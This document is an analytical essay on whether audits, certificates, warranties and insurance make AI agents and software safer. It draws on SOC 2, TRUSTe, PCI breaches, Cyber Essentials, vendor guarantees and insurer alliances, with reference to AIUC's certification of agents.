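SOC 2 is an auditor's report, although many companies advertise it as a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes broad criteria, such as restricting access to a company's systems. The company's managers choose the controls to meet those criteria, such as a two-step login. They also choose and pay the accounting firm that examines the controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

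Letting managers choose the controls makes sense, because a three-person start-up can't run its security the way a bank does. But it means two companies with clean SOC 2 reports may have promised their customers very different things.

Companies used to prepare for an audit by collecting screenshots and policy documents by hand. Vanta, Drata and similar vendors sell software that connects to a customer's cloud accounts, gathers much of the evidence automatically and identifies missing controls. The vendors also introduce customers to audit firms that know the software. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Vanta's annual recurring revenue at about $220 million when it raised money in 2025, and Drata's at $98 million in January 2025.

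These introductions give auditors a second conflict of interest. An auditor that gets 200 clients a year through a software company, rather than just one, probably can't risk annoying it, and the company wants quick audits because speed is much of what it sells. AIUC could have similar influence over its auditors, since they need its approval to do AIUC-1 work.

### The accusations against Delve

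In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the compliance-software start-up Delve fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and told clients they complied fully when it had skipped major requirements. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusations cover SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international security standard, and include that Delve steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

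Delve disputes this. Inc. reported that the company, which investors had valued at $300 million, attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. Sacra puts the number of nearly identical reports at 493. Templates are a reasonable explanation for the similarities, since auditors reuse wording and companies that run the same software will have similar controls. But templates wouldn't explain conclusions written before the auditor had examined anything, which is the more serious accusation.

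The accusations remain unproven. Blake Oliver, who writes about accounting, had not verified them but thought them specific enough to take seriously (*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*). A finding by the accounting profession or a court would be stronger evidence than the reaction of Delve's customers, some of whom quickly announced that they were moving to competitors.

One of those customers was Lovable, which later obtained an AIUC-1 certificate. The accusations are unrelated to that certificate, but they suggest an advantage of AIUC's attack tests, which another laboratory can rerun. It is harder to check afterwards whether an auditor really looked at the access logs.

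IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, which would include Delve's customers if the accusations are true. A start-up that passed such a report to a hospital in good faith might still have broken its contract with the hospital.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, many websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. Microsoft and eBay used the seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

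Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered, using a virtual computer that it then scanned for spyware. It also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

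Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here they were less likely, since about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones.

Certified sites may simply have had more features for SiteAdvisor to find fault with. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites that had email forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but didn't disappear.

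A better objection is that TRUSTe never promised to police most of this behavior. Its rules didn't limit how many emails a site sent or prohibit spyware in the site's downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week. Maxmoolah could still keep its seal because its privacy policy allowed it to share the address. Edelman replies that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. This reply is convincing, although Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and so had some interest in treating SiteAdvisor's tests as the right measure.

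TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site that has improved may still be worse than the average site that never applied. Similarly, AIUC's figures on how much agents improve between tests don't show whether certified agents are safer than others.

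Edelman blames the result on lax entry requirements, which give the worst sites the most reason to apply. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A well-known shop gains little from it because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses might earn an extra $20,000 from people the seal reassures. A strict certifier would make the unknown site stop selling addresses, its most profitable practice, so the site wouldn't apply. If the certifier mostly accepts what applicants write about themselves, the site can earn the extra $20,000 and continue selling addresses.

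TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessment. Edelman found that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have deteriorated over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8 percent of members were by January 2000 and 3.4 percent by January 2006. These figures cover all of its members, not just the most visited ones, and assume that a site's later behavior reflects its earlier behavior. Edelman suggests that the respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. AIUC's first customers include well-known companies with reputations to protect, so its later, lesser-known customers will be a better test of its standards.

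The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal was stricter than TRUSTe's and did better on quality, but it was less successful as a business. Websites had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, about 1 percent, though three is too few to rule out luck. The program had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates and then closed to new applicants. Its maximum fee was slightly lower than TRUSTe's, so price doesn't explain why websites preferred the easier seal.

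### The penalty for skipping reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported.

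TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive said the company regretted not living up to "our own standards". The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while TRUSTe could charge a single member 40 times that amount for a year. The final order, which the commission approved in March (FTC, 2015), also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. That ban probably mattered more than the money. Inside Privacy noted that the order did not address the companies that had displayed the seal.

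The FTC acted because TRUSTe had broken a specific public promise, and a broken promise is much easier to prove than a low standard. AIUC has made a similar promise, to test agents every quarter. Skipping a retest would save AIUC work and avoid an awkward conversation with a customer, and buyers would be unlikely to notice. Publishing the date of each agent's latest test would let buyers check.

### When a certified company is hacked

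Businesses that handle card payments have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created. The largest of these businesses normally undergo an outside assessment every year. If hackers then steal card numbers from a company that passed, its bank or insurer may ask what the assessor missed.

CardSystems, a payment processor, passed an assessment under Visa's earlier rules in 2004. The next year it emerged that hackers had broken in and exposed up to 40 million card accounts. Merrick Bank, which had worked with CardSystems, sued the assessor, Savvis, and put its losses at about $16 million.

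Heartland Payment Systems had also passed its assessment before it disclosed an even larger breach in January 2009. Visa temporarily removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, and a Visa executive said no hacked company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This may be true, since investigators who search a hacked company will usually find a broken rule. But if a breach always means the company had stopped complying, no breach can count against the standard or the assessor. AIUC could make the same mistake by blaming each failure on changes the vendor made after the test, unless it has kept a copy of the tested agent.

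In 2018 two of Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, sued its assessor, Trustwave, to recover $30 million they had paid after the breach. An insurer that has paid a large claim has the money and motive to scrutinize an assessor's work. But it may be more reluctant to sue a certifier that is also a business partner selling its policies.

### Cyber Essentials and its free insurance

Britain's Cyber Essentials is the closest existing example of a certificate that comes with insurance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, runs the scheme with the science and technology ministry. A company called IASME delivers it for them and licenses the firms that assess applicants. There are 380 of these certification bodies, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*. Applicants pay for their certificates, as AI vendors do, but the government owns the standard.

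The standard has five parts: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organization's systems. Both certificates last a year.

UK-based organizations with turnover below £20 million get insurance at no extra charge if they certify the whole organization and ask for the cover. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, AIG's British company carries the risk and a broker, Sutcliffe & Co, administers the policy. The policy pays up to £25,000 in total for costs such as legal claims, data recovery and lost business, after the customer has paid the first £1,000. It doesn't cover money that criminals steal electronically. A company with turnover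 of up to £10 million can raise the limit to £250,000 for £546.56 a year.

The certificate and the insurance can continue without each other. At CyberSmart, a certification provider, AXA XL covered organizations certified before April 2021, and cover then came through Superscript, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. AIG covers them now. The standard continued when an insurer left, whereas AIUC's founders say that losing its insurers would put AIUC out of business. AIUC is therefore under more pressure from its carriers, and buyers of AIUC-1 would have a worse problem if those carriers left.

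The NCSC reports that only 1.1 percent of organizations fail Cyber Essentials, a rate that has fallen for four years in a row. Leniency could explain part of this, since 380 certification bodies compete for fees, but applicants also know the requirements in advance and can get help meeting them. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes such help at Cafcass, an agency that advises family courts. The assessor told Cafcass what to change, and Cafcass had a mock assessment before the real one. Such help creates the same self-review problem as AIUC's help with repairs.

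The basic certificate can miss faults. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, thought it already met about 90 percent of the requirements when it filled in the questionnaire. The outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus later found problems, which Marl fixed. The free insurance requires only the basic certificate. AIG can tolerate that because it can lose at most £25,000 on any one policy, but an insurer covering an AI vendor for millions would need much better evidence.

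AIG doesn't set the standard either. In April 2026 the government was asked in Parliament to align Cyber Essentials with insurers' standards, starting with backups. Narayan (2026), replying for the government in *Cybersecurity*, said it was talking to insurers and brokers about cyber risk. Insurers care about backups because they make recovering from an attack cheaper, even though they don't prevent break-ins. A firm like AIUC can add such a requirement quickly, but it can also drop one just as fast if vendors complain. It would be harder to drop a requirement quietly from a government standard.

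### Where the 92 percent comes from

British officials often say that organizations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92 percent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In an October 2024 speech published by the UK government, a minister said the government could "now prove" the scheme improved security and offered this figure as evidence. If the figure measured the effect of certification, it would be the best evidence that a certificate with insurance attached prevents harm.

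The number comes from the provider of the free insurance, as the NCSC's head of industry assurance explained a few weeks later (Anne W, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*). Neither this article nor the NCSC's brochure gives the number of policies or claims behind it, the years it covers, or the kinds of uncertified organizations in the comparison. The government can't supply these details from its own records. When an earlier parliamentary question asked how many payouts the insurance makes each year, the government answered that it didn't hold the information and that the insurance was a commercial arrangement, according to Parallel Parliament.

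An earlier version of the figure was 80 percent, which Pye Tait Consulting traces to the NCSC's 2023 annual review. The review used claims from 2022 and compared certified organizations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This makes the comparison fairer because both groups have the same limits and exclusions, but the organizations may still differ in other ways.

Organizations that get certified may already have been safer. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified organizations thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway, and suggested that they might be more inclined towards good security to begin with. Pye Tait also noted that the organizations may have overestimated how likely they were to do so.

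The way the two groups get insurance could widen the gap further. A certified company gets cover by opting in on a form, whether or not it expects to need it. An uncertified company presumably has to seek out and buy the policy, and is more likely to do so if it has reason to worry. This adverse selection would raise claims in the uncertified group even if certification had no effect.

Claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks. Assured (2025) reports a government finding that insured organizations rarely claim, even when they could, because they worry about the cost. A certified company may forget that it has a free policy, or claim on a larger one it bought separately. The free policy also requires it to keep installing software updates, so a company that has fallen behind might not bother to claim. If certified companies claim for a smaller share of their attacks than other companies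 do, the 92 percent figure overstates how much safer they are.

Even so, a difference between the groups could explain the whole figure only if certified organizations would have made 92 percent fewer claims than the others without the certificate. If they would have made half as many claims, certification still cut their claims by 84 percent. If they would have made a fifth as many, it cut them by 60 percent. The controls probably prevent some attacks, but nobody can tell from the published figure how many.

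There is other evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls dealt with 99 percent of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit from the internet. But this doesn't establish that every company with a certificate has put the controls in place.

St James's Place, a British financial company, asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and the NCSC quotes the company's security director as reporting about 80 percent fewer incidents. This evidence is less open to selection bias because the businesses got certified at the request of a powerful partner, not because they were careful enough to volunteer. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved security in other ways at the same time. The result also comes from the more demanding certificate,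 which includes independent tests, so it is weak evidence about the basic one that comes with insurance.

### What the official evaluations measured

The government published Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation on the day of the minister's speech. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held a certificate. IASME and the certification bodies distributed most of the invitations to certificate holders, so enthusiastic holders may have been more likely to reply. The evaluation didn't measure whether certification reduces successful attacks because, Pye Tait explained, attacks may be infrequent and organizations may not want to disclose them.

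Of the certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Organizations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which suggests that confidence is a poor measure of actual security. When Pye Tait Consulting asked whether using Cyber Essentials to manage suppliers had reduced incidents, 8 percent had noticed a reduction, 35 percent had not, and 57 percent couldn't tell.

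Later official work has not filled the gap. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and charities over several years. The share of businesses reporting adherence to Cyber Essentials rose from 23 percent to 30 percent in a year, but the survey did not ask about formal certificates. It also found that organizations were more likely to adopt all five controls after a harmful incident. That could make Cyber Essentials look less effective than it is, because some organizations that adopt it have already proved to be easy targets.

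In December 2025 another parliamentary question was about how many of the organizations that reported a cyber incident had already adopted Cyber Essentials. Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that the government knew which organizations were certified but not whether they had reported an incident, and again cited the 92 percent figure.

Sceptics also cite a weak statistic, the national total of cyberattacks. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the government's praise for the scheme with record levels of attacks. But it also reported that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organizations held a certificate, so even a perfect scheme would hardly have changed the total.

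The government could get a much better answer at little cost. It already pays for some small organizations in vulnerable sectors to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and had funded 554 by the time the NCSC published its brochure. If more apply than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare incidents at the organizations it funded with incidents at those it didn't. The two groups would differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference afterwards would very probably come from the certificate and the help that goes with it. A few hundred organizations may be too few to reveal a difference if serious incidents are rare, but the study could also count unpatched computers and other weaknesses.

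AIUC and its carriers will face the same problem if they announce that certified agents produce fewer claims. Unlike Cyber Essentials, AIUC tests each agent by attacking it before helping the vendor repair it. Some vendors presumably take that first test, drop out and buy insurance elsewhere. A carrier could compare these vendors' claims with those of certified vendors whose agents did equally badly in the first test, which would control for much of the difference between careful and careless companies.

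## Insurance and guarantees supplied by the seller of the agent

Cyber Essentials ties its free insurance to a government standard, which a company can meet with any supplier's products. Some sellers of AI agents now offer cover only with their own product. This cover may be insurance, like the ElevenLabs policy, or just a promise from the seller. Either could appear on a website as "up to $1 million", but they can pay different people for different losses.

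### Who gets paid

Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent wrongly grants $300,000 in refunds, and the retailer can't get the money back. The vendor's guarantee pays at most $100,000. The vendor's contract caps what the retailer can recover in a lawsuit at $60,000, and each insurance policy has a $20,000 deductible.

| Type of cover | Who pays | Retailer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own guarantee | The vendor, from its own funds | $100,000 |
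| Vendor's guarantee with an insurer behind it | The vendor, which gets $80,000 back from the insurer | $100,000 |
| Liability policy that protects the vendor | The vendor pays $20,000 and its insurer $40,000, if the vendor is legally liable | $60,000 |
| Policy for the retailer's own losses | The retailer's insurer | $280,000 |

The insurer behind the guarantee matters to the retailer only if the vendor couldn't otherwise pay. Even then, the insurer's contract may be only with the vendor, so the retailer should ask whether it could claim directly against the insurer if the vendor went bankrupt.

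In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) distinguish first-party cover, for damage to the policyholder's own business, from liability cover, for harm to others who then sue. They argue that companies that build or use agents need both kinds. Several of them work for AIUC, insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is useful. Wrongful refunds are the retailer's own loss, so first-party cover suits them best. If the agent had leaked customers' data instead, the retailer would also need liability cover.

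Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the underlying AI model, because one failure could affect too many policyholders at once. A policy with that exclusion could pay the retailer nothing if such a failure caused the refunds.

### Why a guarantee can be a good sign

A used-car dealer knows which cars are likely to break down, and the buyer doesn't. A dealer who promises free repairs for six months will lose money on bad cars, so the buyer can take the promise as evidence that the car is reliable. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, apply this reasoning to security software. They point out that a warranty, unlike certification, costs the vendor money only when the product fails.

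Suppose a good agent has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each year and a bad one has a 10 percent chance. A guarantee that always pays $100,000 after a failure costs the good agent's vendor an average of $1,000 a year per customer and the bad agent's vendor $10,000. If buyers will pay an extra $5,000 a year for an agent with the guarantee, the good agent's vendor gains by offering it and the bad agent's vendor loses.

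The signal disappears if the guarantee rarely pays. In this example, the average payment after a failure has to exceed $50,000, or the bad vendor can afford to offer the guarantee too. A cap of $20,000 is therefore too low. A $1 million guarantee also falls short if its exclusions and conditions rule out 24 of every 25 failures, because its average payment is then only $40,000.

Insurance can also weaken the signal. If half of all vendors are bad and an insurer can't tell which, it might charge every vendor $5,500 per customer to take over the $100,000 guarantee. Offering the guarantee then costs good and bad vendors the same. An insurer that inspected each agent could restore the difference by charging good vendors $1,000 and bad ones $10,000.

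Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, reaches a similar result for professional firms that promise to catch an AI system's mistakes. In the model, W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how good the firm is. If the insurer charges no more than expected claims, the range of job sizes over which one guarantee can separate good firms from bad ones is proportional to at most:

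W + qK

If a firm puts up $1 million of its own money and $9 million from an insurer that never inspects it, it gets no wider a range than it would with $1 million alone. If the insurer does audit the firm and the audit works half the time, the range is as wide as it would be with $5.5 million of the firm's own money. An AI vendor that advertises a famous insurer's backing should therefore be able to explain what the insurer inspected. Bauer adds that a guarantee becomes redundant once clients learn enough of what the audit found, so a buyer who can read a thorough test report may not need the guarantee as a signal, though it could still want the payout.

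### What cybersecurity warranties paid for

In 2014 the security company WhiteHat promised to refund any customer that was hacked and to pay up to $250,000 of the resulting costs. Its founder, Jeremiah Grossman, hoped such promises would drive out "snake oil". *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) lists more than 20 similar announcements over the following decade.

Woods and Moore read 15 warranties, or the vendors' descriptions of them, for their 2020 article. Ten offered only to repair or replace a faulty product. Five covered some consequences of an attack, such as hiring investigators and notifying customers, and one of those paid only for ransoms. None covered regulatory fines or claims by other people. A monitoring company paid only for breaches by sophisticated, persistent attackers, although simpler attacks should be easier to detect.

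Most of the warranties set vague conditions, such as "proper maintenance", which left the buyer unsure whether a claim would succeed. Stricter conditions were clearer but could be hard to meet. One vendor required customers to give up the right to change its product's settings.

Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties shifted too little risk onto vendors to fix the market, but that they weren't purely marketing. A buyer can at least learn from a detailed exclusion what the product can't do, so an AI vendor's guarantee is worth reading even if the buyer never expects to claim on it.

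The advertised limits could be misleading too. Woods and Wolff found that Rubrik's $5 million backup warranty paid that much only to customers storing five petabytes of data, while those storing half a petabyte or less got $250,000. Two other vendors advertised $1 million but paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer with 50 infected machines could get no more than $50,000.

CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company hadn't paid a warranty claim in four years, according to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*. An excellent product or narrow terms could explain this. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and so competes with warranties, reports that 6.6 percent of large businesses made an insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, 1,000 large customers would make about 260 claims in four years. Even a very good product would probably not prevent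 all of those losses, so narrow terms must explain at least part of CrowdStrike's record. Coalition also found that four of the six warranties announced before 2020 had apparently disappeared.

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence in favor of warranties. It compares 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. Woods worked for Coalition at the time, so this result ran against the employer's interest. But customers can't easily see how many attacks a product stops, and their ratings also reflect other factors, such as customer service. Despite the many ratings, the comparison also includes only five vendors with warranties.

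### What AI agent sellers promise

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets new customers of its Fin agent ask for their money back within 90 days if they have had at least 250 paid conversations. Intercom refunds only what the customer spent on Fin, up to $1 million, and can withdraw the offer at any time. If the invented retailer had paid $30,000 in fees, a guarantee like this would return $30,000 of its $300,000 loss, provided the retailer discovered the loss and asked in time.

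The offer is still a useful signal of whether customers like the product. Customers don't have to prove that anything went wrong, so the offer would soon become expensive for a vendor with many unhappy customers. It is a much weaker signal about rare accidents, since most customers won't have one in their first 90 days.

Intercom also promises to pay $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65 percent of conversations, according to its *What is the Fin Guarantee?* To qualify, a customer must join a special programme and have more than 250,000 conversations a month. The payment isn't limited to the customer's fees, so Intercom has significant money at stake. But the payment depends on how many conversations Fin resolves, which could conflict with safety. People who receive refunds they weren't owed have little reason to keep complaining, so an overly generous agent might have a higher resolution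 rate.

Fini (2025), which also sells a customer-service agent, cancels the bill for the first 90 days if its agent misses agreed performance benchmarks. To qualify, a customer must handle at least a million support requests a year and let the agent deal with 100,000 interactions during the trial. These requirements exclude small companies, which are least able to test an agent themselves.

A stronger guarantee would cover specific harmful actions and set money aside to pay claims. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a system in which the vendor writes its promise as a rule that software can check, such as "email only people on this list", and deposits collateral before anyone uses the agent. Software records what the agent does, and the vendor commits to a digital fingerprint of the record so that later changes can be detected. A customer who suspects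 a violation posts a bond and files a challenge. A verifier then checks the record against the rule, and valid claims are paid from the deposit.

This deposit scheme would address the vague terms of ordinary guarantees and the risk that the vendor can't pay. It works best for rules that are easy to check, such as "Never refund more than $200 without human approval." But an agent could obey that rule and still refund $150 each to thousands of people who weren't owed anything. The deposit could also run out if many customers claimed at once.

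*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the best case for letting vendors insure the agents they sell. Whoever sees an agent's actions and near misses in real time can price the risk and step in to reduce it, so vendors could sell verified and insured agents as "liability-as-a-service". An outside insurer that sees only an annual report is at a disadvantage. But the vendor may also hold the evidence for any claim against its own guarantee, so a retailer buying the agent should insist on keeping a copy of the logs.

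### Apple and Cisco's insurance offer

In June 2017, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said companies that used both Apple's and Cisco's products should pay "significantly less" for cyber insurance (Insurance Journal, *Cheaper Cyber Insurance in the Works for Apple, Cisco Customers*, 2017). On stage with Cisco's chief executive, Cook argued that this combination was safer than competing technology such as Android.

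Allianz (2018) described a cyber insurance offer in which the broker Aon assessed a customer's security and suggested improvements. Customers that used Cisco's ransomware protection or certain Apple devices could then qualify for better terms from Allianz, including a lower deductible or no deductible. Allianz said it had evaluated the technology, but its announcement gave no claims figures to show that these customers were safer. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, welcomed the insurers' recognition that Apple products offered "superior cyber protection".

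Cisco also saw a sales opportunity. Its resellers sold Cisco's products but not the insurance, and one of Cisco's directors told CRN that the offer would introduce them to "new buying centers", such as risk managers with a say in security spending.

The partners don't appear to have published how many companies bought the cover, what claims they made, or whether the offer formally ended. Allianz helped launch a similar programme with Google in 2021, according to PR Newswire's *Google Cloud, Allianz and Munich Re Partner to Revolutionize Risk Management* (2021). The Apple and Cisco offer is evidence that insurers will tie better terms to particular products, but without published results it can't show whether those products justified the terms.

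### Google Cloud's insurance partners

Google's programme now includes Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, according to *Expanding our Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage* (Hansen and Shokrai, 2025), which doesn't mention Allianz. A customer uses a Google tool to check its cloud settings against an industry benchmark, fixes any problems, and sends the report directly to an insurer through the tool. The insurer sets the price and issues the policy to the customer, so this cover can pay the company that uses the AI.

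Beazley replaces the usual application with a one-page statement for some companies that operate mainly online. Munich Re asks for more in its version, including a written account of security across the whole company. This is sensible because Google's report covers only what the customer runs on Google Cloud.

The policies cover only "Google-related AI workloads", so a retailer whose agent uses another company's model should ask whether that agent qualifies. The settings report would also be of little use in assessing the risk of wrongful refunds, because an agent can issue them even when its cloud account is perfectly configured.

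This arrangement has a big advantage over insurers' usual questionnaires. Woods and Wolff note that data from a cloud provider doesn't depend on customers' own answers and that insurers can collect it regularly. They also cite an insurer's finding that users of Google's office software had the fewest incidents. This may be because careful companies are more likely to choose Google, but an insurer can reasonably give a discount for a product whose users make fewer claims, whatever the reason.

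### When the vendor brings the customers

An insurer in one of these alliances gets customers through the vendor, so criticizing the vendor's product could lose it business. Suppose an alliance brings an insurer 1,000 customers, each worth $2,000 a year in profit, and the insurer then finds a flaw in the product that adds $500 to each customer's expected claims. If it ends the discount, the vendor will send the customers to a rival. The insurer would lose $2 million in profit to avoid $500,000 in claims, so it has reason to keep quiet unless the flaw adds more than $2,000 per customer to the claims it expects to pay.

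The vendor and the insurer can depend on each other. Under a 2023 deal, the security company Sophos offered Cowbell's insurance in its marketplace, and Cowbell offered Sophos's monitoring service in its own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sophos partners with Cowbell to provide easier access to cyber insurance* (2023). Sophos customers could also share security data with Cowbell, which may well have improved the insurer's pricing. But each company would lose sales by finding fault with the other.

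Discounts can also steer buyers towards a worse product. Suppose one agent causes $10,000 a year in insured losses and another causes $6,000, but only the first comes with a $5,000 discount on insurance. If the two agents and their policies otherwise cost the same, the retailer will choose the more harmful one. Competition between insurers should eventually correct this if they can tell which agent is safer. The Geneva Association reports that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by cyber risk, despite decades of experience in that field.

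Insurers can be strict about products when no single vendor controls their access to customers. In 2019 the broker Marsh asked eight insurers to judge which security products reduced risk. They approved 17 of more than 150 products (Claims Journal, 2019) and 15 of more than 90 in the next round (Insurance Journal). Customers that used an approved product could be considered for better terms.

Before the first results, Forrester's *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* dismissed the scheme as a promotional campaign for insurers and vendors. The low approval rates are evidence against part of that criticism, but they don't prove that the insurers picked the right products. Marsh itself warns that approval is not a guarantee of performance or a certification.

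Several AI insurers could assess agents together and offer the same discount for every agent that passes the same test. A vendor could still arrange insurance for its customers, but it couldn't buy them a discount that a safer rival's customers don't get.

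## Whether insurers reduce harm or only claims

If AIUC bore a full share of every claim, carriers rechecked its tests, and no vendor could buy leniency, AIUC would have as much reason as any insurer to reduce claims. That would protect the public only if fewer claims meant less harm. An insurer can reduce claims by making AI agents safer, but also by helping customers hide evidence or by excluding the worst losses from its policies.

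### What cyber insurance achieved

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, then charge less to companies that adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers never did this and that AI liability insurance will disappoint in the same way.

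Most cyber insurers reportedly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This crude pricing can keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spends $200,000 on better security may get no discount for it. Insurers had little data for pricing risk more accurately, because the law didn't require companies to report most incidents and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

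Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses two-step login even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that many insurers kept the questionnaires because a more intrusive check might drive customers to a competitor.

AIUC's attack tests address part of this criticism because they measure what an agent does, not what its vendor writes on a form. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers may price some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. They are much more doubtful about agents that give wrong advice or transfer money incorrectly.

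### Why lawyers keep findings unwritten

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that insurers often learn little even from the attacks they pay for. They interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose a report.

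One lawyer explained that if a client receives nine written recommendations, adopts only three, and is later attacked through one of the other six weaknesses, someone can use the list to help sue the client. Insurers therefore almost never receive written findings. They tolerate this partly because they also pay for the lawsuits, and partly because they could lose customers by insisting on them. One underwriter had to rebuild a ransomware model from personal understanding rather than data.

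Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and some insurers were already starting to demand more of their customers. One had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over investigators' reports. But the interviews explain how an insurer can lose money on attacks for years without learning how to prevent them.

The same thing could happen with the refund agent. Suppose it handles a million conversations a year and leaks a customer's personal details in 1 percent of them, which leads to $100,000 in insured claims. A filter that costs $20,000 a year would halve both the leaks and the claims. A lawyer who keeps the findings out of writing would cost $10,000 and could cut the claims by 60 percent without preventing any leaks. The vendor and its insurer would together save more by hiring the lawyer. Claims would then be $40,000, so adding the filter would save only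 the $20,000 it costs.

AIUC could require vendors to provide a written account of every serious incident as a condition of keeping the certificate. Vendors would resist if plaintiffs could obtain these accounts. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping material from investigations of cyberattacks confidential, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack.

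### The case for insurers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is the most detailed reply to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout works for AIUC, but says the research was finished before that job began and that AIUC did not fund it. In the paper, Trout thanks Schwarcz and AIUC's co-founder Dattani for comments.

Trout accepts that insurance causes moral hazard and asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. Those efforts are most likely to outweigh it where companies already take too little care. Suppose a fireproof wall costs $3,000 and saves its owner $2,000 in expected damage and the neighbors $4,000. The owner won't build it, but an insurer that covers the whole street would pay for it. The same reasoning applies to the safety research that AI companies neglect. However, Trout acknowledges that a rival insurer can win customers whom the first insurer has made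 safer, so this argument works best for an insurer with most of the market.

Trout says cyber insurers have also improved their methods by scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring particular defences, such as two-step login. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' worries with making two-step login standard. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, though, so its spread doesn't show how much insurers contributed. A required defence can also give an insurer grounds to refuse payment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that policyholders are recovering a smaller share of breach costs, and that disputes often concern whether they maintained their defences.

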